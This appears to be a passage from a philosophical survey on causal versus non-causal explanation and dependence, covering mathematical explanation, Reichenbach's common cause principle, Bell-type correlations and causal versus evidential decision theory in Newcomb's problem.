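Kroedel's *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence* (2019) reaches a more tolerant view by setting a weaker requirement for causation. A headache occurs exactly when one of its possible physical realizers (the physical states that would amount to having a headache) occurs. If none of these had occurred, the hand wouldn't have moved. So if the headache hadn't occurred, the hand wouldn't have moved. Kroedel takes this kind of dependence to be enough for an earlier event to cause a later one, which allows the physical state to be a cause too.

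His test also lets in some strange causes. Suppose someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and is electrocuted. The ladder conducts electricity, but it is also opaque, and practically no ladder that wasn't opaque would have conducted. By his test, then, the ladder's opacity caused the electrocution. Kroedel accepts this but adds that the opacity has little explanatory relevance. That seems right but incomplete, because someone trying to avoid electrocution also needs to know that making a ladder opaque, for example by painting a fibreglass one, doesn't in itself make it dangerous.

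These replies mostly support the claim that there are causes above the level of particles. They don't show that any explanation is non-causal, but they do undermine the idea that an event's complete physical cause is the only thing worth citing to explain it.

### What if things had been different?

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) provides a test for distinguishing the ladder's conductivity from its opacity in explaining the electrocution. Woodward holds that an explanation should answer "what if things had been different?" questions. In a causal explanation, the answers concern what would happen under interventions. Insulating the aluminium would have prevented the electrocution, but bleaching it would not.

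Some philosophers still expect an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different, but they don't require the dependence to be causal. Povich takes this view in *The Narrow Ontic Counterfactual Account of Distinctively Mathematical Explanation*. The bridges fit this broader standard well. If a bridge were added between two of the areas that have three, the four areas would have 5, 4, 4 and 3 bridges. Only two areas would then have an odd number, so a successful walk could start in one of them and end in the other. The explanation shows what would have happened with a different set of bridges, without relying on any law about how bridges affect walkers.

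An engineer can add a bridge, but to show that the mathematics itself makes a difference, one would have to suppose the mathematics false. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2017) sets out a way to do this. Its main example is a North American cicada that emerges every 13 years. A predator with a two-year cycle could meet a 14-year cicada at every emergence, but a 13-year cicada only every 26 years. Biologists have suggested that cicadas evolved prime-numbered cycles because, within the 12 to 18 years that ecology allows, these avoid predators best.

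Baron and colleagues evaluate the conditional "if 13 had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" in three steps. First, they hold some facts fixed, including the correspondence between numbers and years in a cicada's life. Then they change the fact in the "if" part by replacing multiplication with a function that gives 13 for 2 and 6 but otherwise matches multiplication. Last, they trace the consequences. Thirteen years would now divide into two-year and six-year stretches, so predators with those cycles would catch the cicadas more often, and a 13-year cycle would no longer be the best.

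The method is also supposed to reject conditionals in which the change is irrelevant:

| Supposition | Consequence for the cicadas | Would they lack 13-year cycles? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 has the factors 2 and 6 | Predators with two-year and six-year cycles catch them more often | Yes |
| 12 has the extra factors 5 and 7 | A 12-year cycle gets worse and 13 stays best | No |
| 13 has the factors 19 and 23 | No predators in the model have such long cycles | No |

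The procedure requires careful choices about what to hold fixed. If every link between numbers and the world stayed fixed, a change in arithmetic might alter the law of gravity, and then there would be no galaxies and no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore hold fixed only the link between numbers and cicada years. They don't try to justify this choice, because they aim to show what one must hold fixed if the conditionals have the truth values they assume.

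Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, objects that there is no clear way to keep contradictions out when we imagine a change to mathematics, that it is sometimes unclear what would follow from the change, and that making the change adds nothing to the explanation. As an example of the first problem, if 2 × 6 is 13 but six twos still add up to 12, multiplication is no longer repeated addition. Baron and colleagues had already answered that ordinary conditionals also leave details unresolved. When people ask what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown a rock, they don't work out what would have stopped her arm. That is a fair reply to the first objection, but I expect most biologists would agree with Kasirzadeh on the last.

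 They can compare a 13-year cycle with a 14-year one and learn why the first is safer, without ever supposing that 13 is composite.

A more basic difficulty is that, on David Lewis's account, a conditional is trivially true if its "if" part couldn't have been true. "If 13 were composite, cicadas would have 13-year cycles" and "If 13 were composite, cicadas would not have 13-year cycles" are then both true, and neither can show that the mathematics made a difference. Anyone who explains things with such conditionals, which philosophers call counterpossibles, has to reject that part of Lewis's account. Functional decision theorists face a version of the same problem.

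### Running the explanations backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's explanations work equally well in reverse. Suppose Mary has shared all her strawberries evenly among her three children. It follows that she didn't have 23, because three doesn't divide 23. This argument has the same arithmetic and form as Lange's, but the sharing doesn't explain why she didn't have 23. That depends on how many she picked or bought. If Marta crosses every bridge in some other town exactly once, then either none or two of its areas have an odd number of bridges. Her walk is conclusive evidence about the layout, but it doesn't explain why the town built its bridges that way.

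The objection adapts an old example about a flagpole. If the pole has height h, its shadow has length l and the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, then tan θ = h/l. The height and the angle explain the length of the shadow. One can also calculate the height from the shadow and the angle, but they don't explain the height. The equation can be used in both directions, so the difference must come from the physical fact that the pole blocks the light. Craver and Povich think the direction of explanation in Lange's examples also depends on physical facts.

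Lange might answer that the original question is partly about having 23 strawberries, but the reversed question isn't about sharing them evenly. Craver and Povich anticipate this answer and reword the reversed question as "Why weren't there 23 strawberries in the pile that Mary shared evenly?" They see no principled reason to allow the first rewording and forbid the second.

In a 2018 reply quoted by Jha and colleagues, Lange says that the mathematics can explain why a conditional holds. Here the conditional would be that if a mother has 23 strawberries and three children, she doesn't share them evenly. This weakens the objection, because the conditional is logically equivalent to saying that if she does share them evenly among three children, she doesn't have 23. Arithmetic explains both, so the explanation doesn't need a direction. But direction does matter when someone asks why this mother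 failed this morning, because she had the strawberries before she tried to share them. So the reply works best if the mathematics explains the conditional and physical facts help to explain the particular failure.

Povich has since offered a different reply, using conditionals about what would happen if mathematics were different. Terry spends hours failing to untie a trefoil knot, which is a knot in a closed loop that pulling can't undo. If mathematics had allowed such knots to come undone, Terry would have untied his. Suppose instead that Terry did untie his shoelace, so it contained no trefoil knot. It doesn't seem true that his lace would have contained one if trefoil knots could come undone. The failure depends on the mathematics in a way that the absence of the knot doesn't, and this difference gives the explanation its direction. Povich adds that the truth of such conditionals varies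 with the circumstances, so his full account needs further conditions. Any doubts about supposing mathematics false also apply to his account.

### From explaining to choosing

Suppose Lange is right that the indivisibility of 23 by three explains the mother's failure as well as any cause could. She still can't change that fact. She can eat two strawberries, buy one more, or cut some up. Arithmetic helps her choose, because 21 and 24 are multiples of three and dealing out the same 23 whole strawberries again would fail. But she changes only the number of strawberries or whether they stay whole, not the arithmetic, so causal decision theorists can approve of everything she does.

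Being able to reason about what would follow if the arithmetic were different doesn't help either. Baron and colleagues point out that we can suppose 17 is composite without being able to make it so, just as we can ask how the past might have gone without being able to change it. This is a good defence of their conditionals, but it also means that such a conditional can be true and informative even when nobody can influence its "if" part.

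The reversed explanations also show that an act can be linked with mathematical certainty to an earlier fact without being a means of bringing that fact about. If Mary shares her strawberries evenly, she can't have started with 23, but nobody would try to share strawberries evenly in order to have picked a different number. The comparison with Newcomb's problem is imperfect, because Mary may try to share them evenly and fail, whereas the agent can certainly take one box.

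Causal explanations can be just as useless to a chooser. In the smoking lesion problem, the gene is the best explanation of why smokers get cancer more often, and smokers can do nothing about their genes. The LessWrong reply's inference from the existence of several good explanations to the claim that non-causal dependences can be equally useful is therefore missing a step. An agent comparing two acts needs a reason to think that the fact in question should vary between them, and the divisibility of 23 stays the same whatever the mother does. A functional decision theorist can answer that the output of one's own decision procedure is a special case, because it is a mathematical fact that the agent discovers only by deciding. If that is a good answer, it is because of something about deliberation, and the strawberry and bridge examples don't support it.

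## Must a correlation between a choice and a prediction have a common cause?

When two things often happen together and neither causes the other, people usually look for something that causes both. Hans Reichenbach turned this habit into a principle in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. Suppose that A and B are positively correlated, so that P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B), and that neither causes the other. Then, according to Reichenbach, they have an earlier common cause C, which makes each of them more likely and screens off one from the other:

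P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent. In one of Reichenbach's examples, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor has an 80% chance of illness if it is tainted and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each is then ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. The principle explains this pattern but not every instance of it, since on about 12% of the nights when both actors are ill, the food is fine and they fall ill separately.

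The usual version of Newcomb's problem fits the principle well. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be disposed to take one box or two, and that the act and the prediction each match the disposition with probability 0.95, independently of each other. The probability that the prediction matches the act is then:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The second term covers cases in which the agent acts against their disposition and the predictor misreads that disposition, so the two errors produce a correct prediction. These cases make up one in 362 correct predictions. Choice and prediction are uncorrelated once the disposition is known. Among agents disposed to take one box, for example, the predictor forecasts one box 95% of the time, both for those who take one and for those who slip and take two.

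A common cause can fully explain a predictor who is never wrong only if it settles what the agent will do. Given everything that influences both the act and the prediction, let x be the chance that the agent takes one box and y the chance that the predictor forecasts one box. If those influences screen off the act from the prediction, the chance of a match is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). This equals 1 only if x and y are both 1 or both 0, which means that the common cause settles both the act and the prediction. If x is 0.95, a predictor relying on the common cause alone can be right at most 95% of the time.

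### Sea levels and bread prices

Elliott Sober's counterexample to Reichenbach is that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising for centuries. If each had risen by a fixed amount every year for 200 years, both would have been above average in the same 100 years. In a year picked at random, the probability of a high sea would be 1/2, and so would the probability of expensive bread. The probability of both would also be 1/2, rather than the 1/4 expected if they were independent. The sea level doesn't affect the price of bread, and there is no reason to think that one earlier event causes both to rise.

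One reply is that these figures don't show a correlation of the kind Reichenbach meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can usually estimate a probability from a frequency only if their observations are independent, like repeated draws from an urn. The sea level in one year is close to the level the year before, so 200 years of records are not 200 independent observations. But the entry adds that an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so a rule that excluded the sea levels and bread prices might also exclude the theatre company's illnesses.

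The drawback doesn't seem fatal, because a statistician can correct for a trend. Bread prices probably don't jump in years when the sea rises unusually fast, but the two actors would still tend to fall ill on the same nights, even after allowing for illnesses that last several days. In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001), Sober argues that the attempts to save Reichenbach's principle fail. He grants that one attempt suggests a weaker principle that the original example doesn't refute, but he thinks evolutionary biology refutes the weaker principle too.

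A predictor's forecasts could correlate with people's choices in the same way that the sea correlates with the bread. Suppose it forecast two boxes for everyone before the year 2000 and one box for everyone since, and that, for unrelated reasons, 90% of people took two boxes before 2000 and 90% have taken one since. The predictor has been right 90% of the time without studying anybody. But an agent who knows the date can work out the forecast, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes.

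Nancy Cartwright's counterexample is more of a threat to the principle because it involves no trend. A factory starts a process that has an 80% chance of producing a useful chemical, and whenever it produces the chemical it also releases a pollutant. Given that the process has started, the probability of getting both is 0.8, whereas screening off would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that nobody has found such a factory. In an ordinary factory, some further detail of the process, such as the temperature in the vat, would determine whether the chemical appeared, and that detail would screen off the chemical from the pollutant. A real exception needs a chancy process with no further detail to find, and quantum mechanics may provide one. (Correlations that remain under logical uncertainty, as when someone expects two calculators to agree on a digit of pi that she hasn't worked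 out, may be exceptions of another kind.)

### A game that no shared plan can win often enough

Alice and Charlie are in different cities. A referee in each city tosses a coin to decide whether to show the local player a red or a green card, and the player must answer "plus" or "minus" before any signal could arrive from the other city. The players win if their answers match, unless both see green, in which case they win only if their answers differ. They may agree on any plan beforehand.

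With a plan, they can win at most three-quarters of the time. Suppose Alice will answer "plus" to red. For them to win whenever she sees red, Charlie must answer "plus" to both colours. For them to win when she sees green and he sees red, she must answer "plus" to green as well. But then both will say "plus" when both see green, and they will lose. Any fixed plan fails for at least one of the four combinations of cards. Choosing among plans at random doesn't help, because if no plan wins more than 75% of the time, their average can't either.

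If Alice and Charlie share pairs of entangled photons, they can win about 85% of the time. Each measures the polarisation of one photon, at an angle that depends on the card, and answers "plus" or "minus" according to the result. Alice uses 0° for red and 45° for green, while Charlie uses 22.5° for red and −22.5° for green. For a suitable entangled pair, the probability of equal results is cos² of the angle between the two measurements. That angle is 22.5° for every combination except green with green, for which it is 67.5°. So for every combination of cards, the players agree or disagree as they should with probability 0.854. They can't use the photons to send messages, because each player's answers are half "plus" and half "minus" whatever card the other sees. Experimenters have confirmed correlations of this kind many times, including in 2015 tests that closed the main loopholes.

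John Bell showed in 1964 that no theory of a certain type can reproduce such results. Let λ stand for everything in the earlier state of the world that bears on the answers. Bell's theorem rests on two main assumptions:

- Statistical independence: λ is not correlated with the cards, so P(λ | both cards) = P(λ).
- Local causality: given λ and Alice's own card, the probability of her answer doesn't depend on Charlie's card or on his answer, and the same is true with the players exchanged.

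Local causality implies a version of Reichenbach's equation, with λ and the cards in place of C:

P(both answers | both cards, λ) = P(Alice's answer | her card, λ) × P(Charlie's answer | his card, λ)

Statistical independence then ensures that the mixture of earlier states is the same for all four combinations of cards, and the limit of 75% follows. Local causality combines parameter independence, the claim that the distant card makes no difference, with outcome independence, the claim that the distant answer makes no difference. Bell also took for granted that each measurement has a single result.

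Since the players can exceed 75%, at least one of these assumptions is false. Physicists disagree about which:

| Interpretation | Rejected assumption | Account of the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bohmian mechanics | Parameter independence | A measurement affects the distant particle faster than light |
| Retrocausal theories | Statistical independence | The measurements affect the earlier state of the particles |
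| Superdeterminism | Statistical independence | Something earlier influences both the particles and the choice of measurements |
| Collapse theories, on an acausal reading | Outcome independence | A law correlates the results, with no causal link between them |
| Many-worlds | A single result for each measurement | Every result occurs, in different branches |

Bohmian mechanics, retrocausal theories and superdeterminism all keep a causal explanation, but each has a drawback. Bohmian mechanics requires faster-than-light influences, though nobody can use them to signal because nobody knows the exact positions of the particles. Retrocausal theories require causes that come after their effects. Superdeterminism keeps both locality and the ordinary order of cause and effect, but its common cause would have to determine whatever experimenters use to choose their measurements, which could be the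 cosmic background radiation or a whim.

In *Contingent Free Choice*, Fourny (2019) connects statistical independence with Newcomb's problem. He thinks two-boxers and most quantum physicists both assume that a free choice is independent of everything it couldn't have caused. The parallel is only partial, because two-boxers accept that choice and prediction are correlated. They deny only that the prediction would have been different if they had chosen differently.

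### Cavalcanti's bet

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, Decision Theory, and Bell's Theorem*, used a similar game to construct a quantum analogue of Newcomb's problem. Alice, in Amsterdam, has a long row of sealed boxes, each with a twin in Brisbane, where Charlie is. She presses either a red or a green button on each of her boxes, while Charlie presses buttons at random on the twins. Every box releases a marble marked +1 or −1. A game-show host, Bob, multiplies the numbers from each pair of twins and takes the average product for each combination of colours, with Alice's colour written first. He then calculates:

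F = ⟨red, red⟩ + ⟨red, green⟩ + ⟨green, red⟩ − ⟨green, green⟩

F is another way to score the card game. If all four combinations are equally common, the winning rate is 1/2 + F/8, so a rate of 75% corresponds to F = 2 and the quantum rate to F = 2√2, or about 2.83. Alice can leave with $1,000, or she can play and get $1,000,000 if F comes out above 2.8 and nothing otherwise.

Bob tells Alice that every box already contains a red and a green marble with numbers printed on them. Whoever made the boxes used a mechanism that somehow predicted which buttons she and Charlie would press and printed the numbers accordingly. Alice has watched the show many times and knows that almost everyone who plays wins the million.

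An evidential decision theorist would play, since playing is excellent evidence that she will win. A causal decision theorist, on Cavalcanti's analysis, reasons that the numbers are already on the marbles and that pressing a button can't change them. She therefore considers each possible set of numbers, weighted by a probability that doesn't vary with what she presses. If a pair of twins contains the numbers a(red), a(green), b(red) and b(green), its contribution to F is:

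a(red) × [b(red) + b(green)] + a(green) × [b(red) − b(green)]

One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the whole expression is 2 or −2. Its average can't be more than 2. With so many boxes, Alice sees almost no chance of reaching 2.8, so she takes the $1,000.

Bob could run the game in a laboratory, with entangled particles in place of the marbles. Whether a causal decision theorist should then play depends on how she explains the correlations. If she believes in faster-than-light influences or retrocausation, her causal probabilities agree with quantum mechanics and she plays. If she believes in superdeterminism, she declines, as she does with the marbles. Cavalcanti thinks the acausal view also leads her to decline.

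Cavalcanti adds that the agent should give some nonzero credence, ε, to the hypotheses on which she would decline. Her causal expectation of F is then at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε), which is below the quantum value of 2√2. Repeating the experiment won't reduce ε, because the rival hypotheses all predict the same results. He concludes that Bob can exploit any such agent by moving the threshold for winning.

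Moving the threshold isn't enough. If ε is 0.1, Alice's expectation of F is about 2.75, but she still gives a probability of 90% to a result of about 2.83, since the same physics governs every pair. By causal reasoning, playing is therefore worth about $900,000 to her, and she would turn down the $1,000. Bob has to raise the safe payment instead. If he offers her $950,000 to leave, she accepts, while an evidential decision theorist plays and almost certainly gets a million. They still disagree when ε is only 0.01, but then Alice never gives up more than $10,000.

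Cavalcanti concludes that either CDT is wrong or it makes a practical difference which of several observationally equivalent accounts of quantum mechanics someone believes. According to the tickle defence, agents who know their own inclinations never face a Newcomb-like problem. Cavalcanti thinks his case avoids this defence because nobody could know the hidden variables without being able to signal faster than light.

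Ahmed and Caulton are critics of CDT, but their *Causal Decision Theory and EPR Correlations* (2014) rejects the argument. They object that Cavalcanti treats Charlie's choices as if they were Alice's own acts. Alice doesn't control Charlie's choices, so a causal decision theorist should treat them as part of the state of the world and as possible evidence about the marbles. If the numbers can vary with Charlie's button, F can reach 4 even when they don't vary with Alice's. For example, the numbers could all be +1 for pairs on which Charlie will press red, and +1 except on Alice's green marble for the other pairs. So Alice can't derive the limit of 2 merely by ignoring the correlation between the marbles and her own choices.

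### A bet with one bettor

Ahmed and Caulton's own case involves only one agent. It uses two devices, each with settings 1, 2 and 3, that display "yes" or "no". The devices always agree when they are on the same setting, and agree 25% of the time when they are on different settings. Each device displays "yes" half the time. Schwarz, in *Betting on Collapse*, gives the main bet in dollars. The agent chooses two different settings for the devices, either 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. She then bets either on "same reading", which pays $2 if it wins, or on "different reading", which pays $1. Given the quantum probabilities, the expected payoff is 0.25 × $2 = $0.50 for "same" and 0.75 × $1 = $0.75 for "different".

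Ahmed and Caulton argue that a causal decision theorist will bet on "same" under three of eight hypotheses about such devices. Each of the three includes a correlation that has no causal explanation, which may hold between the particles' earlier state and the settings, between the two readings, or between one device's setting and the other's reading.

They assume that the chances that matter to CDT reflect only causal influence. If the devices don't influence each other, the chance of a reading on one is independent of the setting and reading of the other. But the devices always agree when they have the same setting. As with a perfect predictor, independent chances can guarantee a match only if each chance is 0 or 1, so the reading for each setting must already be settled. There are three settings and only two possible readings, so at least two settings must have the same reading. If the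 agent regards the three pairs of settings as equally likely to match, she gives each at least a 1/3 chance of matching. She therefore values "same" at $0.67 or more and "different" at $0.67 or less. A prize slightly above $2 would break any tie, and she would bet against the quantum statistics.

A causal decision theorist could avoid this by denying that the devices are certain to match when they are on the same setting. But then she would sometimes refuse to pay, say, 99 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if they match, even though everyone who buys that bet wins. Ahmed and Caulton extend the argument to anyone who gives any of the three hypotheses some credence, but they concede that it doesn't work against the many-worlds interpretation. They recommend EDT and would take one box in Newcomb's problem for what they consider essentially the same statistical reason.

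Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper reply in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?* that CDT never required these chances. In Gibbard and Harper's formula, an agent considers how likely an outcome would be if she acted in a certain way. The laws of physics help to determine that, whether or not they describe causes. Someone who thinks that the two readings are correlated by law, without a cause, has already rejected outcome independence, yet Ahmed and Caulton require her to accept it when she bets. Koberinski and colleagues argue that if she did accept it, she would bet against the evidence under EDT as well.

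Ahmed and Caulton anticipated part of this reply. They said that CDT should use single-case chances, which could vary from run to run and so differ from long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that this variation makes no difference, because if the chances in every run satisfy Bell's limit, so does their average. The observed frequencies should approach that average as long as the settings aren't correlated with the variation.

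Schwarz doubts that any kind of chance measures causal influence. Suppose both devices were on setting 3 and the run is over, but nobody has told the agent the result. She can pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the readings match. Buying the bet has no influence on the readings, so this kind of chance of a match would presumably be 1/2 whether or not she buys it. But the readings match, as they had to, and it is hard to see in what sense the chance of a match is still 1/2.

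These replies succeed against the hypotheses that a law correlates the readings or links a setting to a distant reading. They also don't commit a causal decision theorist to taking one box. In the bet, the agent sets both devices, and the law gives the chance of a match for the settings she chooses. The unexplained correlation is between the readings, not between her act and something already in place.

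The hypothesis that the earlier state is correlated with the settings is harder for CDT, because the agent's choice is then evidence about something already settled, as in Newcomb's problem. Koberinski and colleagues answer that another theorem by Bell, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker rules out the hidden variables that Ahmed and Caulton describe. That answer seems weaker, because the theorem concerns states that would fix results for every possible measurement, and it has less force if the state is correlated with the measurement that the experimenter will actually make. A causal decision theorist may do better to say that the hypothesis is very improbable and accept small losses on bets designed to exploit the remaining doubt.

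### Entanglement and the predictor

If the acausal interpretation of collapse theories is right, Reichenbach's principle is false. Each measurement result still has a physical account, in which a source emitted the particle, the particle travelled to the device, and its state and the device's setting fixed the chance of "yes". The underpinning claim also still holds, because the source established the correlation when it produced the entangled pair. But even a complete description of the pair as it left the source doesn't screen off one result from the other. Two events can therefore each have a physical account even though their correlation has no common cause of the ordinary kind.

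A predictor could use this. Suppose the agent and the predictor are far apart, each with one of Ahmed and Caulton's devices on setting 1, and they use the devices at the same moment. The agent plans to take one box if her result is "yes" and both if it is "no", and the predictor fills the opaque box only if its own result is "yes". As long as she keeps to her plan, the prediction is always right, although on the acausal reading nothing earlier settled what she would do. But once she has seen "yes", she knows that the box is full or soon will be, and an evidential decision theorist would then abandon the plan and take both boxes. Newcomb's predictor studies people instead, so it relies on an ordinary common cause that the agent doesn't fully know.

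## Why should causal dependence have priority in choosing?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that something in her makeup links her choice to the money. Two-boxers think she should take both boxes anyway. Their most familiar argument is that taking both dominates taking one, because it leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not the million is there.

An argument of the same form can give terrible advice. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. She has excellent reason to believe him. When she comes back, the windshield will be either broken or intact, and either way she would rather have kept her $10. So keeping the money dominates paying, but if she keeps it, she will have to spend $1,000 on a new windshield.

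Causal decision theorists therefore apply dominance only to states that the agent knows she can't influence. This rules out the argument for the moviegoer, who can influence the state of her windshield, but not for Newcomb's agent, who can't influence what the predictor did yesterday. One-boxers agree that the moviegoer should pay, but they can argue that this is because the windshield is much more likely to be intact if she does. On their view, dominance works only when the probability of each state is the same given either act, which rules out using it in Newcomb's problem too. Both views imply that the moviegoer should pay, so dominance reasoning alone can't show that the causal view is correct.

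### Dependency hypotheses

The version of CDT that Lewis set out in his 1981 paper *Causal Decision Theory* has the causal restriction built in. He called the causal hypotheses that his agent averages over "dependency hypotheses". With K for such a hypothesis, the value of an act is:

U(A) = Σ_K P(K) × D(A & K)

Suppose the moviegoer considers three hypotheses about the extortionist:

| Hypothesis | Her credence | If she pays | If she refuses |
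|---|---|---|---|
| He does what he says | 0.90 | −$10 | −$1,000 |
| He smashes the windshield regardless | 0.05 | −$1,010 | −$1,000 |
| He never smashes anything | 0.05 | −$10 | $0 |

Paying comes to −$60 and refusing to −$950, so she pays.

The weights in this calculation are unconditional credences. She uses 0.90 for the first hypothesis in both columns, whereas the evidential formula would use P(K | A), her credence given the act. The difference would matter if extortionists who approach generous people tended to be honest. Paying would then be some evidence that this man keeps his word, but it wouldn't make him keep it, so Lewis would still use 0.90. Each hypothesis already covers everything her act would bring about, and her act doesn't affect which hypothesis is true. Lewis accused the evidential theory of recommending an "irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside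 the agent's control.

### Conditionals that run backwards

Gibbard and Harper's formula, with its "if I were to do A" conditionals, agrees with Lewis's about Newcomb's problem as long as the conditionals leave the past alone. As Dorst reports, they defined a state S as causally independent of the choice between A and B when:

(A □→ S) ↔ (B □→ S)

In words, S would obtain if the agent did A exactly when it would obtain if she did B.

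English speakers sometimes use backtracking counterfactuals, which are conditionals about how the past would have differed if the present had been different. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), Lewis discussed an example of P. B. Downing's. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But a backtracking argument leads to the opposite conclusion. Jim is proud and would never ask so soon after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

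Lewis thought that counterfactuals are vague, and that people usually settle the vagueness by holding the past fixed until shortly before the supposed event. Backtracking, which lets the earlier past vary with that event, needs a special context. He had a theoretical reason to set it aside, since he analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals, and backtracking would make effects count as causes. "If the barometer hadn't fallen, there would have been no storm on the way" sounds true on a backtracking reading, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. There is also a practical reason to set backtracking aside, since pushing the needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm.

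The two readings give different results in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent takes both boxes and finds only $1,000. If she had taken just the opaque box, then on the ordinary reading she would have got nothing, but on the backtracking reading she would have got $1 million, because the predictor would have foreseen that choice.

Dorst argues that Gibbard and Harper's formula favours one box. He thinks a reliable predictor gets the choice right in nearly all the nearby possible situations as well as in the actual one. It might, for instance, know the laws of nature and everything that will affect the agent's decision. "If I took one box, the predictor would have put in the million" is then true, and so is "if I took both, it would have left the box empty". The state of the box therefore fails the test for causal independence, and on Dorst's scale of values one box scores 100 and two boxes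 score 10. He concludes that the test is faulty, not that the choice causes the prediction, and he points out that the test also fails in harmless cases. If Dorst goes to the zoo today, then a year ago he was a year away from going to the zoo, and if he stays at home, he wasn't. That fact about last year varies with his decision today, but his decision doesn't cause anything to happen last year.

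Spencer and Wells avoid the problem by stipulating that □→ never backtracks. *Two-boxing is irrational* objects that, before deciding, an agent facing an infallible predictor might say both "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted it" and "if I were to take both boxes, the predictor would have predicted it". The non-backtracking reading implies that one of these sentences is false even though the predictor never makes mistakes, which is doubtful as a claim about English.

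Causal decision theory needs a conditional that tracks influence, whether or not it is the one English speakers use most. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* takes the relevant reading of the conditional to be the one that holds fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice. That rule is sensible for a causal theory, but anyone who follows it has used causal independence to pick out the right conditionals, and so can't use those conditionals to explain why causal independence should matter.

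### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a simpler objection: they end up with more money. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that they do well because the predictor rewards people in advance for a choice that he, Lewis, considered irrational.

Lewis also asked whether anyone could reverse the case by richly rewarding people for choices that are irrational by the evidential standard. He decided that such a case would be contradictory, because once the predictor has convinced people that a certain choice earns a million, that choice has the higher evidential value and is no longer irrational by that standard. Only one-boxers can therefore use the taunt. A two-boxer can deny that this favours EDT, since the evidential formula simply ranks acts by how well the people who perform them can expect to do, and the two sides disagree about whether to rank acts that way. Lewis considered the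 result a standoff, in which each side could consistently keep its view.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, tries to end the standoff by attacking the two-boxers' claim that the poorer among them had no opportunity to get more. In a Frankfurt case, a man decides by himself to do something, but a hidden device would have forced him to do it if he had been about to decide otherwise. Many philosophers say that the device deprives him of any alternative, although it never switches on. Ahmed argues that people who say this can't defend two-boxers by claiming they had no opportunity to get more. That defence is still available to anyone who denies that an idle device takes away alternatives.

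Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, suggests that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth she creates over the long run, not the wealth she has. By a causal measure, each person who takes both boxes creates $1,000 that she would otherwise have left behind, however rich the one-boxers are. This describes well what two-boxers are trying to do, but it is unlikely to convert one-boxers, who will say that leaving the thousand is how they get the million. *Richness and rationality* reaches much the same conclusion as Lewis, that the argument from riches doesn't settle the matter.

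Predictors also cause a problem for two-boxers that has nothing to do with advance rewards. In another of Spencer and Wells's cases, an envelope holds $40 and two opaque boxes, A and B, hold $100 between them. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, put all $100 in B if he predicted that the agent would take A, all of it in A if he predicted B, and $50 in each if he predicted the envelope. People who choose a box nearly always get nothing. But the causal formula gives the two boxes values that add up to $100 whatever the agent's credences are, so at least one box is worth $50 or more and the envelope never ranks first. Even an agent who is sure she will take the envelope should be sure that she could get $50 from either box.

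Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope, and they use cases like this to reject causal dominance as a general principle. They still endorse taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the agent there knows which option would actually leave her richer and can let that guide her. An agent facing the Frustrater can't, because any inclination towards one box is evidence that the money is in the other. If they are right, causal decision theorists have to give up or amend their standard formula, but can still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

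### A prediction that is certain to be right

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, accepted that the contents of the opaque box don't depend causally on the choice. He held that another kind of dependence is at least as important, and that it seems to take precedence when the agent is certain that the prediction is correct. From the choice and the correctness of the prediction together, the contents follow logically. His case for taking one box in that limit goes roughly like this:

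1. The prediction is certain to match the act.
2. So the situation that becomes actual will be one in which they match.
3. If the agent takes one box, that situation contains a million dollars for her, and if she takes both, it contains a thousand.
4. When comparing her acts, she should compare the situations that might become actual.
5. So she should take one box.

The ordinary reading of the conditionals violates step 4. On that reading, someone who is going to take one box and get $1,000,000 would think, "If I took both, I would have $1,001,000." But she is certain that nobody will ever take both boxes and get that amount. Horgan concluded that Newcomb's problem is one of the special contexts in which people should use backtracking conditionals.

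The obvious objection is that step 4 begs the question. Comparing acts always involves situations that won't happen. A woman on the tenth floor may be certain that she won't jump, but she still knows that she would fall if she did. Similarly, a chooser's certainty that the prediction will match her choice doesn't show what would have happened to the money if she had chosen differently. Answering that requires holding something fixed. Horgan holds the match fixed and lets the contents vary, as a one-boxer would. But a two-boxer who holds the contents fixed and lets the match fail is open to the same objection.

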